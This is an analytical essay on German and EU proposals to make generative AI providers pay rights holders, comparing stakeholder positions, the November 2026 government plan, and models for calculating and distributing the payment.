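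Licences seem to serve both aims, because the provider gets the work and the author gets the money, but they can cost too much to arrange. If a provider would pay €5 to train on the ballad from Leipzig, and finding the songwriter and agreeing a contract would cost €50, the two would not make a deal even if both wanted one. Open Future observes that licensing happens mostly between the largest AI developers and the largest rights holders, as one would expect given such costs. A collecting society can spread the cost over millions of songs, but it can license only the rights its members have given it.

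The law could avoid these costs by permitting training and requiring payment for it. This would serve both of the Commission's aims, but the songwriter would lose the power to refuse unless the law let her opt out. Much of the German debate was about whether she should have to give up that power.

### Questions in Berlin and the Bundestag

In November 2025 Justice Minister Hubig told a conference of the Initiative Urheberrecht that she hoped for clear court rulings, and that politicians would have to discuss changing the law if the licensing market did not pick up noticeably. By February 2026 a federal and state government working group on AI and copyright had asked interested associations 14 questions.

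Six of the questions were about new or existing rights in AI output and AI development, rather than the rights of authors. Neither eco nor the Allianz deutscher Designer, an association of self-employed designers, wanted a new right for the development of AI. The designers thought such a right would entrench the biggest companies, and eco thought it would put European AI firms at a disadvantage.

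Later questions were closer to the government's November proposal. The working group asked whether reform should focus on protecting works from use or on payment for their use. It then asked about two models, a comprehensive exclusive right over AI uses and a broad exception with a statutory claim to appropriate remuneration. It did not specify whether that remuneration would depend on training or on output.

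The Bundestag's culture committee held an expert discussion on AI and copyright on 25 February. Initiative Urheberrecht, whose member organisations represent about 140,000 authors and performers, submitted a paper for the discussion, mainly on what Germany could do without waiting for EU action. Four months later the Deutscher Kulturrat, the umbrella body for German cultural associations, answered the Commission's call for evidence. The positions of these groups and of the music collecting society GEMA compare as follows.

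| Group | Training | Payment for output | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA | Providers need a licence | Yes, as part of the licence | Providers should explain suspicious output |
| Initiative Urheberrecht | Only with prior consent | Yes, in addition to payment for training | Presumption of use, access to records, collective lawsuits |
| Deutscher Kulturrat | Licences on fair terms | The EU should examine a statutory claim | Presumption of use |
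| Allianz deutscher Designer | A practical opt-out | Collective payment, including where AI services earn revenue | Standard information that outsiders can check |
| eco | Keep the present opt-out | No statutory claim | No reversal of the burden of proof |

### Consent before payment

Initiative Urheberrecht told the committee that payment does not make up for missing consent. It argued that artists in a market economy need control over their works to exercise their artistic freedom. It drew here on a study that the constitutional lawyer Udo Di Fabio wrote for GEMA. It wants parliament to recognise AI training as a separate use in the Copyright Act. Parliament did something similar in 2003, when it added a right to make works available online. Before then, lawyers had agreed that making works available online was a relevant use, but not on which existing right covered it.

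Germany probably could not require consent on its own. The European Commission describes the 2019 mining exceptions as mandatory, so if training counts as mining, a German consent requirement would conflict with EU law. The initiative's plan therefore depends on its view that training is not mining, and Advocate General Szpunar advised against that view in November.

The initiative's proposals on evidence have less of this weakness. The initiative wants Germany to copy a French Senate bill under which a court presumes that a provider used a work once there is some indication that it did. An output close to the work, a technical analysis or a record of crawling could be enough. The Kassel novelist would still need a technical analysis or a crawling record, because the chatbot invented a first page for her book. Parliament's version would help her more because it depends on gaps in the provider's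 documentation, not on anything she has found. The initiative would also add disclosure in stages, starting with standard reports that auditors can check. Courts could then order confidential disclosure and, if a provider refused, count the refusal against it.

A consent requirement would strengthen the initiative's members mainly as a group, because few of them can expect an AI company to offer them an individual licence. This may be why the initiative also wants collective licences in fields such as journalism and a payment for output. It also wants payment for past training and warns that the time limits for such claims are already running. If a law offered payment in place of consent, members could expect some income but could no longer threaten to withhold their works.

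In *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Kulturrates zum „Call for Evidence“ der EU-Kommission* (2026), the Deutscher Kulturrat makes a similar demand for licences without claiming that training falls outside the mining exception. Like Staats, it expects most rights holders to opt out once they have a practical way to do so, and the exception would then cover little even if the Court of Justice applies it to AI. The exception also permits only copying. It does not allow a provider to make a work available to the public in its output, or to keep copies in a model for purposes other than mining.

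The first part of this argument holds only if opt-outs work, and so far they have not worked reliably. The second part helps only authors whose works are recognisable in the output or remain in the model. A provider might decide it needs no licence for anyone else's work. The Kulturrat seems aware of this, because it asks the Commission to consider obliging AI providers to conclude licences on reasonable terms. German law already imposes such a duty on platforms like YouTube for the videos their users upload.

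The Kulturrat has members on both sides of many contracts, including authors, performers and publishers. They can all support its paper because it asks first for licences, which favour large catalogues, and then for a possible claim that would also reach individuals. The paper leaves open how authors and publishers would divide the money, an issue that kept VG Wort in litigation for years over the copying levy.

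The Allianz deutscher Designer asked for opt-outs that designers can use, not for prior consent. It reasoned that without such opt-outs, any payment scheme would in effect become a compulsory licence. The present system is particularly difficult for designers because their logos and brochures usually appear on clients' websites, where designers cannot add a rights reservation themselves.

### Paying for output

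GEMA believes a single payment for training data is not enough, because generated music keeps earning money and competing with its members' songs long after training ends. It offers a licence that covers both training and generated music, and a statutory payment could bring in money from companies that never sign it. But GEMA can negotiate the price of a licence, and the Munich judgments have strengthened its position. If songwriters had to allow free training to share in a statutory payment, GEMA would have fewer rights to license.

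The Deutscher Kulturrat would use a statutory claim mainly for output that no longer resembles anything in the training data. A flat payment would cover cases like the travel agency's ballad, while licences and lawsuits would still deal with recognisable borrowing. Collecting societies could claim the money much as they do for private copies. Initiative Urheberrecht goes further and supports combining a new exclusive right with a paid exception, as Staats had outlined in his lecture.

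The same Kulturrat paper warns about statutory claims. Since 2021 German law has entitled authors to payment from upload platforms for certain uses of their works. By June 2026 the platforms had paid nothing, and many cases are pending before the arbitration board and the courts. In one respect this is a closer precedent for AI than the hard-drive levy, because the companies that owe the money are large online services. Under a right to payment for AI output, rights holders could easily receive nothing for the first five years as well.

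The designers' association expects such payments to be late and small at first, since nobody has good data on which works AI systems use and how intensively. It also points out that some collecting societies base a creator's share on the fees she reports from her ordinary work. If a designer who earned €40,000 a year loses half of her commissions to AI, her reported fees fall to €20,000 and her share of the fund falls too, even though the payment should help people in her position. The association therefore wants new measures for distributing the money.

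It also thinks that AI companies should pay where they earn their revenue, which is often in applications and services rather than in training. Some of its members already use generative AI successfully in their work. If providers passed on the cost of such payments, these designers would pay a little more for their subscriptions but might also receive a small cheque from a collecting society.

### The case for leaving the law alone

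eco, which has about 1,000 member companies, answered the working group's questions with a defence of the present rules. It argued that a statutory claim would need a costly administration, that official tariffs often miss the market value of creative work, and that different national schemes would make it harder to develop AI across borders. Compulsory licensing might also breach international copyright obligations and provoke trade disputes. An EU-wide payment would answer the objection about national differences, at least within Europe, but not the others.

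eco's main argument against paying individual authors is that a model's value comes from the quantity and variety of its data. No single work makes much difference, and there is no direct causal link between a particular work and a particular output. This is a good reason not to pay the songwriter a fee each time someone generates a ballad, but a weaker objection to a common fund, since the model still depends on the works as a whole.

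The association also stated that no one can reconstruct training data from a finished model. Three months earlier, the Munich court had found recognisable song lyrics in OpenAI's models. Elsewhere, eco qualified its argument, saying that individual payments have no basis as long as developers prevent overfitting (excessive adaptation to training data, which can lead to memorisation), though the Munich case suggests that they do not always do so.

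If the law stays as it is, eco's members keep free access to works whose owners have not opted out, and they avoid having to report revenue or output to collecting societies, which would help smaller companies most. But eco also calls legal certainty essential for investment, and under the present law AI companies are arguing in court about what counts as mining and whether a model contains copies. Clear permission to train in return for a levy would cost eco's members money, but it might give them more certainty than the exception they are defending.

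## What the German government proposed in November 2026

On 9 November 2026, Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig outlined the payment from AI providers to rights holders that the German government had settled on. She spoke in Berlin at the 14th copyright conference of the Initiative Urheberrecht, an annual event that Marco Urban, in FREELENS's *KI Newsletter #31* (2026), likens to a national party conference for copyright. The payment is of a kind that eco opposes, and it comes with a condition that the main creators' groups had not offered to accept.

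### Hubig's argument

At the previous year's conference, Hubig had put her hopes in the courts and the licensing market. She looked mainly to the EU to secure fair payment for authors, according to Initiative Urheberrecht (2025). Since then GEMA had won twice in Munich, but only over songs that people could recognise in the output. Kai Welp of GEMA told the research centre ZEVEDI that the society has no legal means of finding out which works a company has trained on, so it examined the output instead. He called this a detour that yields strong evidence but not conclusive proof.

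Hubig's plan would require AI providers to pay rights holders for the content their models generate. According to Cornelißen, she considers a rule that covers only training insufficient because the Munich court applied American law to Suno's training in the United States. EU law does apply to what a model generates in the EU, wherever the company trained it. If the payment is due whether or not the output contains anything recognisable from existing works, nobody has to prove which works went into the model.

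She had another reason to look beyond training. Six days before the speech, Advocate General Szpunar had issued an opinion that Article 4 covers AI training. If the judges agree, authors who have not opted out can expect little from claims over training in Europe either.

Hubig's argument depends on where generation takes place, because a user in Munich can prompt a song that a server in Virginia computes. If the server's location decided whether payment was due, a provider could escape it by moving its computers, whereas a rule based on the user's location would reach every service with European customers. The government seems to intend a rule based on the user's location. Schwarzkopp reports that it aims to give rights holders "a fair share of the value added" through the use of AI systems in the EU.

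Content can be generated in one place and compete with human work in another. A studio in Los Angeles could generate a film score there and show the film in German cinemas. A European composer might lose a commission, but the score would not trigger the payment because it was generated outside the EU. A Hamburg agency that generated a jingle for a campaign in Brazil would trigger the payment, even if it would otherwise have hired a musician in São Paulo.

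The idea had been circulating for at least a year. Drexl (2025) argued in a November 2025 presentation that payment should not depend on the output reproducing a work, and that the law of the place where a company markets its service should apply. Cornelißen also points to Staats's lecture and to GEMA's evidence to the Bundestag, but finds no proof that the government took the idea from either. He adds that the collecting societies would benefit, since they would manage a potentially large new income and deduct their costs from it.

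### Who would owe the money

The other details come from dpa's report of 27 November, which several outlets repeated. The government had not published the submission by 28 November, so some points that seem open may be settled in the submission but missing from dpa's report.

Providers of generative AI services would pay. Schwarzkopp names Suno, Udio and Google's Lyria as examples. Under Staats's plan, the businesses that use the output would pay instead. Collecting from a few dozen providers is easier than collecting from every advertising agency in Europe, and Cornelißen expects the providers to pass the cost on to customers anyway.

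But many services run on another company's model. A small firm in Cologne might sell an app that writes verses for greeting cards, using a model it rents from OpenAI. The firm offers the service, but OpenAI's computers generate the verse. Charging both would mean charging twice for one verse, while charging only the firm would require collecting societies to pursue payment from thousands of small companies. One possible solution is to follow the copying levy, under which manufacturers, importers and dealers can all be liable for a device but the societies collect only once.

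Free models could leave the same gap as under Senftleben's levy, unless the law treated a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers as a provider.

AI providers would owe the payment for generating content, whether or not anyone publishes or sells it. If a podcaster generates 20 jingles and uses one, the law could charge the provider for each of the 20. It could instead base the amount on the provider's revenue. The published accounts do not make clear which of these the government wants.

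### Output that competes with human works

Providers would pay when their models produce content that competes with works made by people, according to tagesschau's *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026). GEMA (2026) had used similar words in February, warning that generated content increasingly competes directly with human works and threatens their economic basis. This wording describes the problem clearly enough, but it is hard to turn into a legal test.

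A father might ask a music generator for a birthday song for his daughter, while the travel agency from the Leipzig example asks it for a ballad about a harbour. Only the agency would otherwise have paid for music. The provider receives two similar prompts and cannot tell which user would have paid, so a test applied to each output separately would hardly work.

A simpler test would be the type of service. A music generator makes the kind of thing musicians sell, so the law could treat all its output as competing, including the birthday song. Senftleben's levy and the levy on hard drives both work roughly like this.

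General chatbots are harder to classify, because the same subscription produces short stories, recipes and spreadsheet formulas. Cornelißen thinks advertising copy and generated pictures would probably count, but finds it completely unclear whether computer code or a list of software tests would. If code counted, software companies would fund a large part of the payment. Programmers could reasonably expect a share, since copyright protects computer programs and they lose work to AI too. If code didn't count, lawmakers would have to explain why they protect the market for copywriters' work but not for programmers'.

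In his presentation, Drexl doubts that AI replaces human work at all. He describes generated output as an empirical approximation that cannot substitute for human works, and concludes that anyone who wants to promote AI has to promote human creativity. The songwriter can still lose a sale to a generated ballad today, even if next year's model needs new ballads. But Drexl's argument gives a different reason for the payment, which is to keep people writing the songs that AI companies depend on.

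### A share for authors or for rights holders

A Justice Ministry spokesman told the news agency dts that it was an "important concern" for authors to share appropriately in the value that generative AI creates, according to UNTERNEHMEN-HEUTE. He was describing a share of gains rather than compensation for losses. A company that gives away a music generator to attract customers to its other products could ruin the market for background music while earning nothing from the generator itself. It would owe a great deal if it had to compensate for losses, but very little if it had to share its gains.

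The German position seems to consider both the harm to human creators and the provider's gains. A provider pays if it harms creators by competing with them, and the reference to value added suggests that the amount would depend on its gains.

The spokesman referred to authors, but the accounts of the submission refer to rights holders, who include publishers and record labels. That difference was decisive in the litigation over VG Wort's payments to publishers. None of the accounts specifies how the payments would be divided between authors and other rights holders.

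The legal form of the payment also needs settling. Deutschlandfunk's *KI-Anbieter sollen für Inhalte zahlen* (2026) describes a new duty to pay, while Schwarzkopp describes a new remuneration claim. A claim would belong to rights holders, and collecting societies would have to pay them the proceeds. A duty to pay without such a claim could also finance a cultural fund that owes individual authors nothing. The government probably means a claim, since the money is supposed to go through collecting societies to rights holders.

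### What it means to allow free training

AI companies can already train without payment on works whose owners have not objected. According to an article from the German music information centre, miz, rights holders find it very hard to understand why the law should allow this, given the enormous consequences for them. The German model would keep this training free but add a payment for generated content. Rights holders who object could still refuse and negotiate. On paper, nobody would have fewer rights than today, and rights holders who now get nothing would be paid.

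Most people with works online have never said anything about AI training, and it is unclear whether their silence would count as permission. Cornelißen writes of rights holders who release their works for training, which suggests a deliberate act. If silence were enough, everyone who has posted a holiday photo could in principle ask for a share. If the law required a declaration, a poet who had never heard of the scheme would receive nothing, although companies could still train on her poems under Article 4.

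Many songwriters may not be free to offer their music to AI companies for nothing. LG München I's *Endurteil v. 31.07.2026* (2026), the judgment against Suno, quotes supplementary agreements that songwriters or their heirs signed with GEMA. These give GEMA the exclusive right to use their music in AI systems, including for training and in the output. A songwriter who has signed one would need GEMA to make the offer for her or return the right.

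Existing models complicate the choice further. If she opts out in 2028, a model that trained on her ballad in 2025 may still be on the market, and she would apparently lose her share of the payment for its songs. Someone who opted out in 2021 and changed her mind in 2028 might be paid for songs from models that had never used her work. A fair rule would probably have to depend on when a provider trained each model, but a charge on output was supposed to make that kind of information unnecessary.

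The condition also weakens the argument from competition. The songwriter in Leipzig loses the travel agency's €1,500 whether or not she has allowed training on her ballad. If the payment were compensation for that loss, she should receive it either way. Limiting it to those who allow training makes it look more like a deferred fee for the training, with an amount that depends on how the AI business develops. Providers, though, seem to owe the payment for all competing output, even from a model trained only on licensed works.

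It is also unclear whether the payment would cover output that reproduces a work. Hubig wants providers to pay whether or not works are recognisable. If the payment also settled songwriters' claims over lyrics that a chatbot prints word for word, rights holders who joined the scheme would give up the kind of claim that GEMA won in Munich. If it did not, providers would pay and could still be sued over the same song. Staats avoided this problem by requiring the output to keep a sufficient distance from any particular work, and a German draft would need a similar rule.

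Neither Cornelißen nor Schwarzkopp mentions a new permission to train, so AI companies would be paying while keeping an exception they already have. However, they might gain more material to train on. If better opt-outs would otherwise lead most authors to refuse, as Staats and the Kulturrat expect, a payment could persuade many of them not to opt out.

### Refusal and individual licences

Rights holders who object to training would negotiate their own licences with AI companies and receive nothing from the common payment. The government wants to make objecting easier and to let rights holders check whether companies comply. The designers' association AGD (2026) had said that the present system was not standardised, could not be verified and demanded too much of ordinary creators.

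An easier form would help rights holders object, but checking compliance is harder because someone has to compare the list of objections with the works a company used. The company would have to keep records and show them to an auditor or authority. No such auditor or authority appears in the accounts of the submission. The Commission's planned register of works could supply the list of objections, and the collecting societies could use the same list to exclude those who objected from the payment.

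The two options would also affect each other's value. If half of all stock photographers allowed free training, the company behind an image generator might have enough pictures and little need to buy licences from the other half. A company that already pays for every generated image would probably offer less for a licence. De la Durantaye's proposal would limit such double payment by requiring the output payment only where there is no paid licence. Under the German model, rights holders who sell a licence don't receive the output payment, but the company that buys the licence apparently gets no discount.

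"Individual" licences might also include those that GEMA negotiates for many songwriters at once. If so, a songwriter could object to free training and still earn money from AI through GEMA. Otherwise, only rights holders large enough to negotiate alone would have much use for this option.

### Compliance wherever a company trained its model

The government also wants anyone who offers a model on the EU market to show that it complies with EU copyright law, wherever it was trained. The AI Act already requires providers to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The German plan would apparently go further by requiring them to demonstrate actual compliance.

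This supports the licensing option. A company that could ignore a German record label's objection by training in Virginia would have little reason to buy a licence from the label. It would have more reason to buy one if ignoring the objection meant keeping the model out of Europe.

It is hard to say what compliance means for copying that EU copyright law does not cover. Hubig argues for charging on output because training abroad is hard to regulate, yet the duty to show compliance is meant to cover that training anyway. The two are consistent if the duty is a condition for selling in Europe, like a safety standard for imported toys. A company that trained its model in Virginia, for example, would then have to act as if European opt-outs had applied there.

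To show this, a provider would have to prove that none of the works in its dataset came with a valid objection, possibly for billions of files that it collected years ago. The published accounts do not specify which authority would check the evidence, whether failing would carry a penalty, or whether the duty would apply to existing models. Schwarzkopp doubts that it could achieve much now that tools like Suno are so widespread.

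The government warns that new rules could make foundation models, the general models that companies build their services on, more expensive or harder to get. The payment would mainly affect the price. The duty to show compliance seems more likely to affect availability, since a foreign provider that could not document old training data might withhold its model from Europe. German companies that build on the model would then lose access to it, and German authors would receive no payment from it.

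### The separate plan for the press

Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Kommt ein EU-Vergütungsmodell?* reports better protection for media companies. According to Cornelißen's fuller account, however, the government is asking the EU to review whether copyright law has gaps where AI systems search the web for current articles and summarise them, and whether publishers can enforce the press publishers' right. It has not proposed a separate payment for these summaries.

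The press needs separate treatment because a chatbot can summarise this morning's article without having trained on it. Publishers then lose visitors and the advertising and subscription income they bring. The press publishers' right doesn't cover links or very short extracts, and it expires two years after publication. The most important gap a review would find is probably that the right doesn't cover facts retold in new words, but closing that gap would give publishers some control over news itself.

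A summary is also a text that competes with a human work, so the general payment might cover it. A publisher could then receive a share only by allowing free training, even though its complaint has nothing to do with training.

### A freelance photographer

A photographer in Rostock takes pictures of craftspeople for magazines and company brochures. She is one of the self-employed photographers FREELENS represents, a group particularly exposed to generative AI. Under current law, she almost certainly earns nothing from AI training, whether or not she opts out.

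Under the German model, a photographer could allow training and receive a share through a collecting society, presumably VG Bild-Kunst. The reports list texts, music and videos as examples of competing output but don't mention photographs, though it would be strange to leave them out. If her share were €30 a year and refusing gave her a one-in-a-hundred chance of a €1,000 licence, the licence would be worth €10 on average, so she would do better with the payment.

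Her refusal would hardly weaken an image generator, since training takes very large amounts of protected material, as de la Durantaye explained in her *Stellungnahme* (2026) for the Bundestag. If most photographers refused together, AI companies might have to negotiate with them. But each photographer would still gain €20 by accepting, so the scheme could collect permissions even from those who would prefer that nobody gave permission.

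This is a serious objection for photographers, although the present law doesn't give them much bargaining power either. A collective licence would deal with the problem better if enough photographers gave a collecting society the right to refuse on their behalf.

### A major record label

Warner Music and Universal Music already have what the German model offers rights holders who object. They refused unlicensed use, sued, and then settled with Suno and Udio as part of licensing deals. They would have had much less leverage with a right to payment but no right to refuse.

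A major label would therefore probably keep negotiating. Opt-outs that it could verify and a duty on foreign providers to show compliance would strengthen its position. But smaller labels that allowed free training on their music would give music generators an alternative to the major label's catalogue, and the major label would receive nothing from the common payment when generated songs took listeners away from its artists.

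The label might not have to choose one option for all its recordings. If the law let rights holders decide work by work, it could license its 50,000 most popular recordings and release another 500,000 that hardly anyone plays. It would then collect licence fees for the hits and a share of the common payment for the rest. Depending on how the societies divided the money, a large rights holder could receive much of it, even though the scheme was intended to appeal to small ones.

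A label's choice can also bind performers. A singer has her own right in her performance, but her contract normally lets the label decide how to exploit the recording. If the label objects to free training and signs a licence, she might lose her share of the common payment and depend on her contract for any part of the licence fee. The copying levy doesn't carry this risk, because GVL pays performers regardless of what their labels have agreed with streaming services. The label's own choice is limited too. If GEMA, which represents songwriters, insists on a licence for the song, the label cannot make the recording available for training by giving up its own right, because the recording also contains the song.

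### A regional newspaper

A daily paper in Lower Saxony can opt out of AI training today, but AI companies have mostly made licensing deals with much larger publishers. The paper can also invoke the press publishers' right when a chatbot reuses the wording of its recent articles, though the scope of that right depends on whether the Court of Justice follows Szpunar.

Under the German model, the paper could allow free training on its archive and share in the payment for generated texts. It is unclear whether the paper would have to hand over its articles. If it only had to refrain from objecting to training, it could keep articles behind its paywall, where crawlers without a subscription could not lawfully access them. If it had to hand them over, it would be giving away what its subscribers pay for. The freelance reporters who wrote some of the articles might also have kept rights that the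 publisher cannot release.

The chatbot's answer is the greater threat to the paper. When the council votes to close the swimming pool, a resident can ask a chatbot what happened and read two sentences based on the reporter's article instead of visiting the paper's website. If the paper has objected to training in the hope of a licence, it also gets no share of the general payment for those two sentences. It would have to wait for the review and any law the EU might adopt afterwards, while still paying the reporter who covered the meeting.

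## How the payment could be calculated and shared out

Neither Cornelißen nor Schwarzkopp reports a rate for the payment, a base for calculating it or a rule for dividing the money. Depending on those choices, the photographer in Rostock could receive €100 a year or less than €1.

### What to charge for

The simplest way to calculate the payment is as a share of the revenue a provider earns in the EU. *Stellungnahme für das öffentliche Fachgespräch des Ausschusses für Kultur und Medien* (De la Durantaye, 2026) recommended a levy on what AI companies earn within the territory. Open Future proposes charging providers a percentage of their EU revenue from supplying access to AI models. Companies already record their sales, and a start-up with few customers would owe little.

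Basing the payment on revenue works badly for free services. A search engine that offers a free image generator earns money from advertising, but nobody can say how much of that money comes from the image generator. The law could set a minimum charge per active user for such cases.

Models built into other products raise a similar problem. If an office program costs €12 a month with a writing assistant and €9 without, €3 a month is a reasonable base for the payment. If the company stops selling the cheaper version, someone has to estimate what the assistant is worth.

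If the payment were based on the number of outputs, it would also apply to free services, but a fixed amount per output would take a larger share of the price of cheap outputs. A Suno track costs a subscriber two cents, so a charge of one cent per track could take half the price, while the same charge would be negligible for a studio that pays thousands for a generated film score.

Many providers already count tokens for billing, and a token charge would make a novel cost more than a poem. But programming agents use a great many tokens, and many models generate long reasoning that the user never reads, so software developers would probably pay much of the bill. A charge per user is easier to administer, but the provider would pay as much for someone who asks for one recipe a month as for an agency that generates a thousand jingles.

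Basing the payment on revenue, with a minimum per user, is probably the least bad option. It still leaves a gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Open Future would charge only when someone supplies such a model commercially, so an advertising agency that runs one for its own campaigns might pay nothing. Open Future admits it has not settled where to draw the line.

### Which output competes

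Whether output competes with human work depends on the test. The table applies three possible tests to five kinds of output, starting with Senftleben's.

| Output | Protected if a person had made it? | Usually replaces paid work? | Type named in reports of the proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop song | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Advertising text | Usually, but not a short slogan | Yes | Yes |
| News summary | Often | Replaces a visit to a news site | Yes |
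| Program code | Usually | Often | No |
| Private birthday poem | Yes | Hardly ever | Yes |

The birthday poem and the advertising text differ only on the question about paid work. A provider cannot answer that question for a single prompt, but surveys could answer it for a whole service, as they do for private copying.

For example, such a survey might find that 40 per cent of a chatbot's use produced texts or pictures that copyright would protect if a person had made them, and that people would otherwise have paid for only a quarter of these. The competing share would then be 40 per cent under Senftleben's test and 10 per cent under the market test. The lower figure would be open to dispute, because people are unreliable about what they would have bought.

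De la Durantaye's argument would also narrow the charge. She points out that general models do not directly replace human works, and that many applications built on them, such as tools for medical diagnosis, do not compete with authors. This is a good reason to assess each service separately rather than apply one percentage to everything a model does.

### A worked example

A simple formula for the payment is EU revenue × the share of that revenue from competing output × a rate. The numbers in the following example are invented. If providers earn €1 billion in the EU, 40 per cent of it comes from competing output and the rate is 5 per cent, they owe €20 million. If collecting societies then deduct 10 per cent for their costs, €18 million is left, which is €60 each when divided equally among 300,000 recipients.

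The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Providers pay | Left to distribute | Each recipient gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €20 million | €18 million | €60 |
| Deduction of 20%, not 10% | €20 million | €16 million | €53 |
| Rate of 1.5%, not 5% | €6 million | €5.4 million | €18 |
| Competing share of 10%, not 40% | €5 million | €4.5 million | €15 |
| 3 million recipients, not 300,000 | €20 million | €18 million | €6 |

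The size of each payment depends most on the number of recipients. The societies' costs, which critics of levies often attack, make little difference. For the whole EU, 300,000 recipients is a low guess, since Initiative Urheberrecht's member organisations alone represent about 140,000 people. If everyone who had ever posted a photograph could claim, there might be 30 million recipients, each due 60 cents, which is less than it would cost to send the money.

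The rates put forward vary widely. The French AI company Mistral has suggested 1 to 1.5 per cent of revenue, according to European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content*. Peukert's *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), which recommended a statutory licence to the European Parliament, gives an example with a much higher rate. In it, AI firms keep about $2.3 billion a year and creators receive about $2.2 billion, or close to half of sales. Peukert warns that such numbers illustrate the model and are not policy advice.

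The gap arises because Peukert looks for the lowest royalty that would fund enough new human work to keep AI systems useful. That cost can be large compared with the industry's sales, because most of the benefit of AI goes to users who pay little for it. A study he cites estimates that benefit at $97 billion a year in the United States, compared with $7 billion in industry revenue. He finds that setting the royalty slightly too high does less damage than setting it too low, but that high administrative costs or weak competition between AI companies can push the best rate towards zero.

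Peukert's royalty pays for access to training data, so it does not translate directly into a charge on output. But it shows that 1 per cent and 50 per cent are both defensible, depending on whether lawmakers want a contribution from AI companies or enough money to sustain creative work.

### Evidence of lost work

The best-known forecasts of how much income creators will lose come from organisations that would benefit from a payment. In January 2024 the consultancy Goldmedia estimated, in a study for GEMA and its French counterpart SACEM, that 27 per cent of music creators' income would be at risk by 2028. It based the estimate on a market forecast and a survey of about 15,000 of the two societies' members. In December 2024 the consultancy PMP Strategy, in a forecast for CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, put the figure at 24 per cent for music creators and 21 per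 cent for people who create films and television programmes. Neither study measured losses that had already happened.

The CISAC study also forecast that AI music would account for about 20 per cent of streaming services' revenue by 2028. So far, people seem to upload far more of it than they listen to. In October 2026 the streaming service Deezer reported nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days (*AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Deezer put the share at 44 per cent in April, a figure that *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites as evidence of how fast the technology has spread.

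These tracks make up only 1 to 3 per cent of Deezer's streams, and in 2025 up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent. If the tracks had 2 per cent of streams and 85 per cent of those were fraudulent, streams by real listeners would make up only 0.3 per cent of the total. But Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so the share may be higher elsewhere. Streaming figures also don't cover cases like the Leipzig example, where the travel agency replaced the songwriter's ballad without using a streaming service.

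Academic studies have found losses in some kinds of work. Peukert's review for the Parliament cites research on freelance platforms, where demand for translation, writing and graphic design fell, as did earnings. On one stock-image platform, the number of images made without AI dropped by about 20 per cent after the platform began accepting AI-generated ones. By contrast, on one freelance platform, demand for AI-related programming grew by 24 per cent. An early study of Google's AI summaries found that overall traffic to American news sites stayed stable compared with traffic in the EU, where Google had not yet introduced the summaries.

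This evidence supports a higher competing share for illustration and routine writing than for chart music, but it doesn't support using one percentage for all creative work. A count of images or jobs on one platform is also weak evidence of how much a typical illustrator has lost.

### Who would bear the cost

Cornelißen expects providers to add the payment to their prices, and Peukert concludes that users bear most of the cost of copyright royalties. In the worked example, the payment is 2 per cent of revenue, so a €20 chatbot subscription would rise by about 40 cents if the provider passed on the full payment.

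A music generator whose entire output competed with human-made music would owe the full 5 per cent. On Suno's $10 subscription that is 50 cents, or a tenth of a cent per track. The travel agency would still choose the generated ballad over a €1,500 licence. At rates like these, the payment would give songwriters some of the revenue but would not protect the market for their songs. Making generated content noticeably more expensive, as Senftleben hopes to do, would require a rate many times higher.

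Providers of free services can't raise prices, but they could show more advertising, limit the number of free images or accept lower profits. Where providers raise prices, European customers would pay most of the money that European creators receive, even if the company charged is in California. Peukert makes this point about royalties for training. This pass-through to customers weakens the idea that the scheme would mainly make foreign technology companies pay.

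### Dividing the money

Suppose a collecting society has €1,000 to divide among ten songwriters. One wrote a hit that accounts for 91 of every 100 plays, and the other nine songwriters account for one play each. If the society divides the money equally, each songwriter gets €100. If it divides the money according to past plays, the hit's writer gets €910 and each of the others gets €10.

Equal shares need hardly any data, but they pay someone with one song as much as someone with a thousand, and the prospect of easy money would attract more claimants. Shares based on past use fit the records the societies already keep, but they reward hits, while Senftleben expects AI to do most of its damage to everyday work such as background music. And if generated songs replace a songwriter's work, both her plays and her share fall. Using plays from before 2022 would avoid that but exclude newcomers.

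CEPA's *EU Copyright Needs Reform to Spur Fair AI* suggests basing payments on the actual or potential economic value of works, then adjusting them so that niche creators also get a fair share. In the example, the society might split €300 equally and divide the other €700 according to plays. The hit's writer would then receive €667 and the other writers €37 each.

Peukert's reasoning leads to a different way of dividing the money. Paying for existing songs does not create new ones, so a fund meant to keep people writing should favour recent work. Paying the heirs of someone who wrote a hit in 1975 may be fair, but it does not serve that purpose. The German position, as reported, refers to a fair share in the value AI creates, which could justify paying the heirs too.

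Dividing the money by presence in training data would tie payments to the works that providers used. The AI Act's summaries of training data are not detailed enough for this, though providers could search their datasets for works in a central register if the law required it. Even then, a match would show only that a work was in the dataset. A dataset may contain hundreds of copies of one song, most of which the provider discards before training. Owners can also be hard to identify. Peukert cites research showing that the number of songwriters and publishers per track has tripled over 60 years, and about 13 per cent of in-copyright books in the EU are orphan works, whose owners nobody can find.

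Whichever distribution formula the societies use, lawmakers would also have to divide the money between authors and companies. Open Future would guarantee authors and performers a share, and give another fixed share to libraries, archives, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. Much useful training material comes from these institutions, but paying them would leave less for people who write songs or novels.

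### Whether software can trace a work's influence

The most precise way to divide the payment would be to pay each author according to how much their work contributed to each output. In principle, a provider could measure this by retraining its model without the work and comparing the results. Retraining for every work would be prohibitively expensive, so researchers have developed training data attribution methods, which estimate the difference.

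ITIF, an American technology think tank, argues in *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026) that no feasible mechanism can pay rights holders in proportion to each work's contribution. Recent research mostly supports this claim about attribution, but ITIF goes too far in using it to oppose any compulsory payment for training, because a fund can divide the money by simpler rules.

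Zhang and colleagues compared the estimates from two attribution methods with artists' true contributions. To measure those contributions, they further trained an open music generator on the catalogues of 22 artists, then repeated the training 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time. Each artist's true contribution was the resulting change in the model's performance on 200 generated pieces.

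The estimates were precise enough for royalties to work better than a fixed fee for at most one of the 22 artists. For six artists, one method's scores tended to fall as the artist's true contribution rose. The two methods were about equally good at ranking, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of roughly a thousand. In a second test, with 100 artists and written music instead of audio, the estimates were not precise enough for any artist.

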